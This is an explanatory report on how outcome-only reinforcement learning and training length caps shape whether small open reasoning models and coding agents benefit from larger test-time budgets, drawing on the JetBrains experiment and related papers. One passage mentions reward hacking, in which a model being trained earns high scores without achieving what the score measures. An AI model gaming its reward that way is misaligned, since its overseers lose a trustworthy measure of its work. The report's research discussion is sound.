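# How outcome-only reward training affects what language model agents do with extra test-time compute

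## What is outcome-only reward training, and what counts as test-time compute?

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the results. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome-only reward is a score that depends only on the final answer or final state, not on the steps that led there.

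Training also limits how long each attempt may run. People who later deploy the model may allow much longer attempts, hoping the extra computation will help it solve harder problems. Whether it does depends partly on how the model was trained. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

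### Policies, agents and rollouts

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the text produces a response. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the situation so far. When a model answers a maths problem in one go, each token is an action, and the situation is the problem plus the tokens already written.

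An agent also acts in an environment, which returns the results of its actions. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial coding agent, the environment is a codebase with an isolated container for running code. The model receives a task and chooses an action containing one or more tool calls (read a file, run a shell command, search the web). It receives the results, then chooses the next action based on everything so far. The final state of the codebase is the outcome. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning, actions and tool results.

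Agent rollouts are typically longer than single-answer reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, estimates that single-answer reasoning takes roughly 500 tokens for school-level maths and 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agent rollouts run from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

### Scoring only the result

Outcome-only training needs tasks with results that a program can check. For a maths problem, the model writes its answer in a fixed format and a rule-based checker compares it with the known answer. For a coding problem, the checker compiles the model's code and runs it on a set of test cases.

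Two releases made this kind of training standard. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking per question. OpenAI described the method only as a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then gave a full training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer although DeepSeek did not reward length.

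Agent developers now use the same idea with additions. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and trained it on groups of rollouts of the same coding problem. The final reward applies to every token the model produced, including the summaries it writes for itself when a task exceeds its context window. But Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalises length and poor tool use, such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Pure outcome-only training is therefore found mostly in research runs on small models, not in commercial agents of this kind.

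### How a final score becomes a training signal

R1's training algorithm was GRPO, group relative policy optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek still used it for the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The difficulty it addresses is that a raw reward carries little information on its own, since a success on an easy task is no achievement. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without that model. It runs a group of *G* rollouts on the same task and compares each with its peers:

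$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r* is a rollout's reward and *A* is its advantage. Suppose an agent makes 8 attempts at fixing a bug and 2 of them pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training then applies the rollout's advantage to every token in it, making each token more likely in its context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

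Rarer results get a larger push. A lone success among 8 attempts gets +2.65. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, the group contributes no signal because there is nothing to compare. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the extra weight that rare results give to very easy and very hard questions among the algorithm's biases.

The full GRPO objective also includes clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, and a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities near those of a reference model, usually the starting model. The original version averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a token in a long rollout affects the update less than one in a short rollout. Cursor removed this averaging because it biases length. It also dropped the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences in behaviour when every rollout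 in a group is equally correct. The division may matter little in simpler settings. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of normalisation on an 8-billion-parameter model learning maths and found similar performance with all of them.

### Why the score cannot pick out the useful steps

In 4 of the 8 attempts at the bug, the agent might re-read a file, with no effect on success. If one of those 4 attempts succeeds, the pushes on re-reading cancel out (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0). But there is a 21% chance that both successes fall among the 4, in which case the net push is +2.31 and training makes the useless re-reading more likely. There is an equal chance that neither does, which gives a net push of −2.31. These figures leave out the length averaging. Such errors tend to average out over many groups, which is why the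 method works at all. Within any one group, though, the number attached to a step depends mostly on the rollout that contains it.

Longer rollouts make this worse. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts. He points out that in a long agent rollout, one bad tool call near the start can make the attempt fail, and the dozens of sound actions that follow are then penalised as heavily as the mistake. *TRACE* (2026) and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) make the same diagnosis. Both propose finer-grained rewards as the solution, so neither is a disinterested source, but the diagnosis follows from the arithmetic of giving every action the same advantage.

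Reading the logs afterwards does not always reveal whether an action helped, either. Zhang proves this with a small example in which a hidden coin flip determines which action the agent takes and every recorded rollout succeeds. The log is then equally consistent with the action helping and with it hurting. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the state just before the step and try the alternative, which is often impractical on a live website.

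### Process rewards, and one task scored both ways

A process reward scores intermediate steps, turns or segments of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version for GRPO in which a grader scores each step and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.

The table shows both methods applied to an invented bug-fixing task with two rollouts, A and B, of three turns each. The step grader gives 1 for a useful turn and 0 otherwise.

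| Turn | What the agent did | Outcome-only advantage | Step score | Process advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reproduced the error | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | Edited an unrelated file | +1 | 0 | −0.71 |
| A3 | Fixed the faulty line; tests pass | +1 | 1 | +0.71 |
| B1 | Reproduced the error | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | Opened the right file | −1 | 1 | −0.71 |
| B3 | Changed the wrong line; tests fail | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

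Outcome-only training reinforces the pointless edit in A2 exactly as much as the repair in A3. It also reinforces reproducing the error in one rollout and penalizes it in the other. Process scoring corrects both mistakes, but it still penalizes B2, a sensible move, because the formula counts B3's penalty against earlier turns too.

The larger problem is how to produce the step scores. They can come from a trained model, another language model acting as judge or, in some domains, a program. Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, for either outcomes or steps, because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

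### Three ways to spend compute at test time

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. An agent can use more by reasoning longer before each action, taking more turns, or making more separate attempts at the whole task.

Reasoning longer and taking more turns both lengthen a single rollout. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that an extra turn brings in new information, while extra thinking reorganises what the agent already has. For example, an agent booking a hotel can reason at any length about the one listing it has opened and never learn that a better one exists.

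They tested this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-contained copies of websites. Prompting the agent to check again after it declared itself finished raised success from about 23% to 28% or more. Using the same compute for longer thinking, or for sampling several candidate actions at each step and taking a vote, gained less than 3%. The test set held 62 tasks, so the improvement amounts to about three more tasks solved, which is only suggestive evidence.

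An agent that makes several separate attempts has to choose among them. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, stress that a deployed agent has no answer key, so a correct attempt is of little use unless something can pick it out. The o1 results show how much selection matters. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one sample each, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. A version trained further for programming attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the submissions and an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362 without a selection procedure.

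The usual measure of what repeated attempts could achieve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers have to estimate it from a finite sample, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. The unbiased method takes *n* attempts, of which *c* are correct, and works out the chance that *k* of them drawn without replacement all fail:

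$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 8 attempts, 2 successes and *k* = 4, that gives 0.79, where the plug-in formula gives 0.68.

Benchmarks average pass@k over tasks, which hides how success rates vary between tasks. A model that solves every task a quarter of the time has a pass@4 of 68%. A model that solves half the tasks half the time, and never solves the rest, has the same single-attempt accuracy but a pass@4 of only 47%. Training can therefore leave accuracy unchanged, or even raise it, while reducing the benefit of repeated sampling.

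### Training budget, test budget and extrapolation

The training budget is the largest number of tokens or turns a rollout may use during training; the test budget is the largest number allowed afterwards. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, write the two situations as separate objectives. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward under a cap:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(y,z)\,] \quad \text{subject to } |z|\le H_{\text{train}}$$

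Here *x* is a problem, *y* its correct answer, *z* a rollout and |*z*| its length. What a user cares about is a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{TestPerf}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(y,z)\,] \quad \text{subject to } |z|\le H_{\text{test}}$$

The test problems may be harder, and the test budget may be many times the training budget. A model extrapolates if its TestPerf is higher at the larger budget than at the training budget. The first objective does not reward this, because no training rollout runs past the cap.

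The definition compares a model only with itself. A trained model can improve a little above its cap and still do much worse than its starting model when both have the same large budget. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three open models of a few billion parameters.

### Why developers cap rollouts

The main obstacle to training at the budget the deployed model will have is compute. The computation for a rollout can grow with the square of its length, so doubling the length cap can quadruple the compute needed, and GRPO needs a group of rollouts for every task. Wu and colleagues add that as rollouts get longer, memory use also rises steeply and reinforcement learning becomes less effective. They argue that even a generous cap would not remove the need to extrapolate, because some later problem will need more than any cap allows.

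Khatri and colleagues found that runaway output lengths make training less stable and less efficient. They capped reasoning at 12,288 tokens in most experiments to get results faster, although their recipe also worked at 32,768. Long agent rollouts cause another problem when training and rollout generation run at the same time, as they do at Cursor. The model's weights change during a long rollout, so the early tokens come from an outdated version of the model. Cursor reduces this mismatch by loading new weights mid-rollout.

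Token caps have risen over time. *DeepSeekMath* used a cap of 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero started at 32,768 and moved to 65,536 late in training, when its accuracy and response length both jumped. *DeepSeek-V4* instead offers several levels of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty and context window.

Some rollouts will hit any cap before producing an answer, and the developer has to decide how to handle them. Khatri and colleagues insert a phrase that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues give truncated rollouts a reward of zero in their standard runs. Under that rule, in a group with 2 successes out of 8, a sound argument cut off one line before its conclusion receives the same advantage of −0.58 as a wrong answer.

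## Do models trained under a length cap improve when the cap is lifted?

Small open models trained under a length cap improve a little when the cap is lifted, then stop improving. The best evidence comes from Zavidnyi and colleagues at the software company JetBrains, who in November 2026 compared trained models with their own starting models at budgets far above the training cap. The trained models did better than the starting models near the cap but much worse at higher budgets.

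### The JetBrains experiment

The experiment used three open models with four to five billion active parameters (those used to compute any one token): Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. All three already reasoned at length before this training. The researchers ran GRPO for up to 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems, with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Only a correct, finished answer earned a reward. The caps were 4k and 8k tokens for Qwen and 1k and 2k for the other two. They were deliberately tight, because the starting models usually needed more tokens to finish. The researchers trained each model at each cap with three random seeds, for a total of 18 runs.

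The test set was the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with three responses to each. The table shows the trained model's accuracy minus the starting model's, in percentage points, averaged over seeds. The last column gives mean response length at the largest budget.

| Model | Training cap | Difference at the cap | Difference at the largest budget | Mean tokens, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
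| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 (64k) | 27.3k → 5.0k |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 (64k) | 27.3k → 6.2k |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 (16k) | 6.9k → 1.1k |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 (16k) | 6.9k → 1.9k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 (16k) | 6.1k → 1.0k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 (16k) | 6.1k → 2.0k |

With 4k tokens, Qwen's starting model scored 1.1% and the 4k-trained version scored 35.9%. With 64k, the starting model scored 78.3% and the trained version 48.1%. Testing only at the training cap would show a large gain and miss the trained model's lower score at 64k. Chance variation between runs cannot explain the reversal, because the three 4k-trained Qwen models scored between 46.1% and 51.7% at 64k, and all 18 runs showed the same pattern.

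The researchers generated each response for these curves once, with a limit of 65,536 tokens, and calculated the score at every smaller budget by giving no credit to responses that exceeded it. The model had no information about the budget. Accuracy cannot fall as the budget grows under this scoring, and it goes flat when a larger budget adds no more correct answers, which happened here mainly because the responses had already ended. The 4k-trained Qwen had 64k tokens available and used 5.0k on average.

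That average is slightly above the old cap, so the model did not learn to always stop by the cap. The whole rise from 35.9% at 4k to 48.1% at 32k comes from responses that ran past the cap and then finished correctly. The model technically extrapolates, but it gains only 12 points over a range in which its starting model gains 64.

The crossover also comes later than readers might infer from the headline numbers. In all six conditions, the trained model was still ahead at twice its training cap but behind at eight times the cap. These results therefore show no loss for a developer who allows only a modest overrun.

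Looser caps seem to lower scores less. In a side experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen with a sentence in the prompt stating the token budget, then tested it without that sentence under a 64k limit. The model trained with a 4k cap scored 52.2% and the one trained with a 16k cap scored 65.0%, compared with 76.1% for the starting model. These are single runs, and the budget sentence itself may have affected training.

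The pattern does not depend on training with competition maths. The researchers repeated the training on 15,000 computer-generated puzzles from 104 families, again with one seed each, and tested on AIME as before. Qwen, trained with a 4k cap, gained 31.1 points at the cap but lost 25.0 at 64k. Gemma, trained with a 2k cap, gained 21.7 points at the cap but lost 15.0 at 16k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2k cap and still lost 10.6 at 16k, so the loss of scaling can appear even when training barely improves performance at the cap.

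### How much of the gain is learning to finish

The 34.8-point gain at 4k does not necessarily show that the model got better at mathematics. At that budget, the starting model almost never finished its reasoning on AIME, and an unfinished response scored zero whatever the model had worked out by then. Even at 32k, about a third of its responses were unfinished. A model could close much of the gap just by learning to stop and write down an answer.

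To measure this, Zavidnyi and colleagues used budget forcing on the starting model. When a response hit the limit, they kept the reasoning so far, inserted the marker that closes it, added a cue for the final answer, and gave the model a small number of tokens to complete it (120 for AIME). They also ran the test on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench v6, which has programming problems with hidden tests. The first two columns below compare ordinary and forced answers at the same total allowance. The trained model's column uses a slightly smaller allowance of 4,096 tokens.

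| Benchmark | Starting model, about 4k to 5k tokens | Same model with forced answers | 4k-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |

On the science questions, forcing the starting model to answer recovers almost nine-tenths of what training appeared to add. Blind guessing would score 25%, so some of the recovered points are luck, but 60% is far above chance, and the starting model had evidently reached the right answer to many of these questions well before it stopped reasoning. Forcing an answer recovers roughly half of the gain on programming and only about a quarter on AIME. Most of the low-budget improvement in competition maths therefore comes from the trained model reaching correct answers in far fewer tokens.

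However, the AIME advantage shrinks quickly as the budget grows. At 16k, the starting model with forced answers scored 45.6% and the 4k-trained model scored 47.6%. Under ordinary scoring, the starting model scored 38.9% at that budget, which made the trained model's lead look larger.

Forcing does not always help. Gemma's starting model typically finished the science questions in about 1.6k tokens, so at 4k there were no unfinished answers to recover, and forcing lowered its score by 3 points. Nemotron was still reasoning at 4k on more than half of the questions, and it gained 21.9 points.

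### Smaller losses on science and coding

Above the cap, training on maths lowered scores on the other two benchmarks much less. At 64k, Qwen trained with the 8k cap scored 2.2 points below its starting model on science and 1.0 below on programming. With the 4k cap, the losses were 9.1 and 9.0 points. Gemma lost about 1 point on science and 5 to 8 on programming at 16k. Nemotron gained 1.0 point on science with the 1k cap and 4.0 with the 2k cap, but lost 9.0 and 4.2 points on programming.

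In several of these cases, the training saves many tokens with little loss of accuracy. The 8k-trained Qwen answered 76.1% of the science questions correctly using an average of 4.6k tokens per question, while the starting model answered 78.3% correctly using 11.2k. For someone paying by the token, two points may not be worth more than doubling the bill. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that such questions often need less extended reasoning, and that many of the starting model's extra tokens therefore don't help.

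The programming result is more doubtful. At 64k tokens, 45% of the Qwen starting model's LiveCodeBench responses were still unfinished, so cut-off responses made the trained model look better by comparison even at the largest budget. When the starting model was forced to answer, with an extra thousand tokens to write the code, its score rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. The 8k-trained model scored 43.4% without forcing, which would have added little because almost all of its responses had finished. Its loss is then about 11 points rather than 1, so the claim that accuracy is nearly unchanged does not hold for code. The trained model may still be the better choice for many purposes, since it used around 8k tokens per problem, compared with 38k for the starting model.

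### Making the trained model continue

If the trained models' only problem is that they stop too soon, making them continue should restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this with the 4k-trained Qwen. They deleted its final answer, removed the marker that ends its reasoning, appended the word "Wait" and let it continue. They did this up to four times, under a 64k limit.

AIME accuracy at 64k did not change, while science scores rose by 2.7 points and programming scores by 5.0. The researchers conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than simply teaching it to stop early.

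This conclusion goes further than the test supports. The four interventions added only about 2.6k tokens per response, bringing the total on AIME to under 8k, while the starting model used 27k. The test shows that these interventions do not bring back long reasoning. It does not show what the model would do with another 20k tokens of useful work, because the model never produced them. The researchers also did not apply the same interventions to the starting model as a control.

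Other evidence suggests that the control would have mattered. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) appended "Wait" up to three times to models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 78.4% to 84.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, but only from 35.7% to 38.4% on AIME 2024, where the two smaller models gained about a point or less. "Wait" does little for competition problems even in models without the JetBrains training, so its failure on AIME is weak evidence about what that training did.

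Ringel and colleagues also found that the scoring method can reverse the result. For their smallest model, "Wait" lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3 points when a program accepted only answers in the required format. It raised accuracy by 2 points when a second language model read the answers the program could not parse.

Telling the model its token budget did not work any better. In the JetBrains side experiment, adding a sentence that gave a 4k-token budget left the starting model's AIME accuracy at 76.1% and shortened its responses only from 27.3k to 23.4k tokens. For the version trained with that sentence, adding it cut the mean response length from 5.6k to 2.5k tokens, and accuracy dropped from 52.2% to 38.3%.

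### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

The JetBrains models gained nothing from a large budget because they left most of it unused. In several 2025 papers, models did use the extra tokens but performed worse.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, appended "Wait" far more than three times to the reasoning of small models, again ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The initial rise is consistent with the gains that Ringel and colleagues found from a few continuations.

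Their explanation is that each continuation makes the model's final answers more varied. When the model's usual answer to a problem is wrong, more varied answers will sometimes include the right one, so accuracy rises at first. Past some point, the added variation mostly moves probability away from correct answers. To support this, they sampled many answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers' entropy rose steeply as accuracy fell. The explanation is plausible for this procedure, in which the experimenters kept overriding the model's decision to stop, but it may not apply to a model that chooses to think for 16,000 tokens.

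Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested much larger models, including the leading commercial ones of the time, without that intervention. They wrote tasks intended to make long reasoning fail. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. When the distraction was Python code, o3 improved with a larger reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4 dropped to about 80%.

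The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the first, they asked for more or less reasoning and compared average accuracy. In the second, they took five responses to the same question and ranked them by length. Only the first method tests whether length affects accuracy. The most dramatic result, a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractors, comes from the ranking and did not appear when they requested longer reasoning. A response may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question, in which case cutting it short would not have helped. The two methods can give opposite results. On logic-grid puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when asked to reason more, yet its longer responses to a given puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones.

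Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high at every length, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Longer reasoning may also fail to help on factual questions, where *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports flat or negative returns.

None of these papers varied a training cap, so they cannot show whether outcome-only training causes the decline. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a cap caused every flat or falling curve. Qwen's starting model, however, kept improving on AIME up to 64k, so the JetBrains result needs a separate explanation. The researchers' own tests suggest that the cause is how training scores truncated rollouts.

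### Evidence from other models

Before the JetBrains experiment, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *e3* that open models level off. They ran a range of open reasoning models on AIME 2025 with budgets up to 32k tokens, roughly 1.5 to 2 times what each had trained with. Accuracy barely changed between 16k and 32k. The models' context windows did not cause this, since pretraining typically covers lengths two to four times the later training budget. The survey was meant to motivate a new training recipe, and it did not include the models that the tested models were trained from. It therefore cannot show whether accuracy leveled off because the models had learned to stop or because the remaining problems were too hard.

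Developers rarely publish their training caps, so Wu and colleagues estimate a model's cap from the length at which it usually stops. They advise that a token limit above that length will bring no gain in ordinary use because the model will not write anything longer. A large context window does not imply a high cap. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 accepts 262,144 tokens, but they judge that its developers trained it to produce about 16k, leaving the rest of the window for long inputs.

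*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial replication, although its purpose was to test a replacement for GRPO's clipping rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with rollouts of only 1,024 tokens, then tested at 16,384. Every trained model, whether trained with GRPO or their own method, scored below the untrained one on all five maths benchmarks. The cap was extreme for a model built to think at length, and each configuration ran once, but the researchers had no stake in the finding.

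*GLM-4.5* (2025) compares two ways of training a model for outputs of up to 64k tokens: using that cap throughout, or starting with shorter caps and raising them in stages. The staged model lost accuracy early as its responses shortened, and the final stage at 64k did not restore it. Raising the cap only at test time is therefore unlikely to help. The comparison used a smaller experimental model, not GLM-4.5 itself. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares caps of 4k, 8k and 16k and finds that 4k substantially hurt complex reasoning. Its reward also favoured brevity, and responses shortened under all three caps, so the cap was only part of the pressure towards shorter responses.

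DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a much larger model, appears to be an exception, because its accuracy and response length jumped when DeepSeek doubled its cap late in training. The models' starting points may explain the difference. R1-Zero began with short answers and a generous cap, so its answers could get longer without reaching the cap. The GLM experiment started from a model that could already write 64k tokens, and the early stages with short caps made its outputs shorter. If so, a cap's effect depends on how it compares with the length the model already tends to write, though no one has tested that directly at R1-Zero's scale.

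Testing only on problems like those in training can also hide the harm done by a tight cap. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varies the training budget on maths tasks while holding the test budget at 4,096 tokens. On problems like those in training, pass@10 stopped improving and fell slightly once the training budget passed 256 tokens. On unfamiliar problems, it kept rising with each increase in the training budget.

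*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the clearest contrary result. The developers gave the model a number stating how much reasoning effort to use, and combined a correctness reward with a penalty proportional to length. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the final model kept improving up to an effort setting of 512, where it solved 41% of tasks in one attempt. Extra reasoning helped over a wider range than before reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron. The report does not include a matching run without the effort setting, so the change could be due to that setting, the long agentic tasks in the training mixture or something else. But it does show that a model can become better at using a large budget even when reinforcement learning penalises length.

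## Why does the training cap change how long a model reasons?

An outcome-only reward gives a correct answer the same score after 500 tokens as after 7,500, provided the answer arrives before the cap. It pushes models towards shorter reasoning only indirectly, through rollouts that hit the cap. Developers often give these unfinished rollouts the same zero as a wrong answer.

### How a cap can favour the worse method

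Suppose a model has two methods for some kind of problem. The short method gives the right answer 30% of the time and always fits under the cap. The long method is right 80% of the time when it finishes, but 90% of its rollouts run past the cap and score zero. The long method averages a reward of 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 per rollout, while the short method averages 0.30. If the model starts out using each method half the time, the average reward is 0.19, and GRPO gives short rollouts an average advantage of about +0.28 and long ones about −0.28. Training makes the model use the short method more often, even though a user with ample time would want the long one.

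Which method training favours depends on how often the cap interrupts the long one. If a fraction *t* of the long method's rollouts hit the cap, its average reward is 0.80 × (1 − *t*), which is below the shorter method's 0.30 only when *t* is above 62.5%. If a looser cap keeps *t* below that threshold, the same reward favours the long method.

This pressure towards brevity also depends on some rollouts in a group succeeding. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* that a group gives no correctness signal if every rollout hits the cap before answering. The pressure therefore comes from problems that a short rollout sometimes solves.

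Models adapt to this pressure quickly. In a training run that *PAEC* (2026) describes, about a tenth of responses hit the cap at first, but the share soon dropped and stayed low. In the JetBrains experiment, the Qwen starting model left 95% of its AIME responses unfinished at 8k tokens. After training with an 8k cap, it left 33% unfinished.

Whether a cap is tight depends on the problem. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measure this with a ratio:

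$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here *H* is the cap and *T* is the number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. When *H*/*T* is close to zero, successes are too rare to learn from. In the experiments, learning was most efficient when *H*/*T* was between 1.5 and 2. The reward was higher for earlier solutions, so the prediction that solutions get faster during training does not directly apply to a reward for correctness alone.

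### Changing one part of training at a time

Zavidnyi and colleagues suspected that the scoring of truncated rollouts caused the lost scaling. To test this, they retrained Qwen3.5-4B several times with an 8k cap, changing one part of the procedure in each run and keeping the number of updates fixed. The table gives accuracy on the 60 AIME problems, with 16 responses per problem. Differences are in percentage points and may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

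| Training | Accuracy at 8k | Accuracy at 64k | Difference from starting model at 8k | Difference at 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2% | 78.8% | – | – |
| Standard GRPO on DeepScaleR | 50.4% | 56.5% | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier data (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder data (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Truncated rollouts masked | 38.3% | 59.7% | +29.2 | −19.1 |
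| Overlength penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answers | 7.0% | 77.2% | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Changed length normalisation | 48.4% | 55.6% | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.001) | 47.1% | 56.2% | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.01) | 32.4% | 70.1% | +23.2 | −8.6 |

Each variant had only one training run. The 95% confidence intervals at 64k extend roughly 8 to 10 points either way, and three runs of the standard recipe in the main experiment ranged from 50.6% to 55.6%. Differences of a few points between variants therefore mean little. The easier data, the forced answers and the strong KL penalty produced differences large enough to take seriously.

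**Easier data.** The starting model exceeded 8k tokens on 24% of its responses to GSM8K, 79% on DeepScaleR and 99% on Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. Training on GSM8K preserved most of the model's accuracy at 64k tokens, as the truncation explanation predicts. But the starting model already solved 92% of GSM8K problems with 64k tokens, so a large share of the groups may have contained only correct answers and provided no training signal. The model may have kept its long reasoning partly because training changed it less.

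The hardest dataset also complicates the explanation. With 99% of responses over the cap, about 90% or more of the groups would have contained only truncated rollouts at the start, and so provided no signal. Yet the loss at 64k was as large as with DeepScaleR. A few informative groups may be enough to start shortening the responses, and as responses get shorter, more groups become informative.

Setlur and colleagues found a similar benefit from easy problems in a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, also trained with an 8k cap. Training on easy maths problems alone gave the best accuracy on AIME 2025 at 32k. Training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems gave better accuracy than easy problems alone on a test with the same mixture at 8k (58.9% against 54.3%), so a developer who tested only at the training cap would have chosen the mixture.

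Masking leaves truncated rollouts out of the update, so the model isn't penalized for them. Compared with standard GRPO, masking lowered the score by 12 points at 8k and raised it by only 3 at 64k, which is within the noise. In the two-method example, masking removes the penalty on the long method, but the only long-method rollouts left to reinforce are the 10% that happened to finish before the cap. Training still never rewards a response longer than the cap, which is probably why masking is not enough.

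Other developers have also had mixed results with masking. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking truncated responses during an early stage with a short cap did not improve scaling at 32k, and that penalising them did not hinder later stages with a higher cap. This suggests that a model can recover from early training under a short cap, but in the GLM-4.5 comparison a final stage at 64k did not restore the lost accuracy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the better choice depends on the stage. Masking can stabilise training, but penalising truncated responses worked better in the final stage at 32k. This contradicts the developers of the coding model DeepCoder, who had concluded that masking helps a model generalise to 64k-token responses.

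The overlength penalty variant subtracts an amount from the reward that grows over the last 512 tokens before the cap, up to a full point, so it penalises even rollouts that only come close to the limit. Its accuracy at 64k was 6.5 points lower than with standard GRPO, which is the direction the truncation explanation predicts. The gap is only slightly larger than the spread between runs of the standard recipe, so it is suggestive at best.

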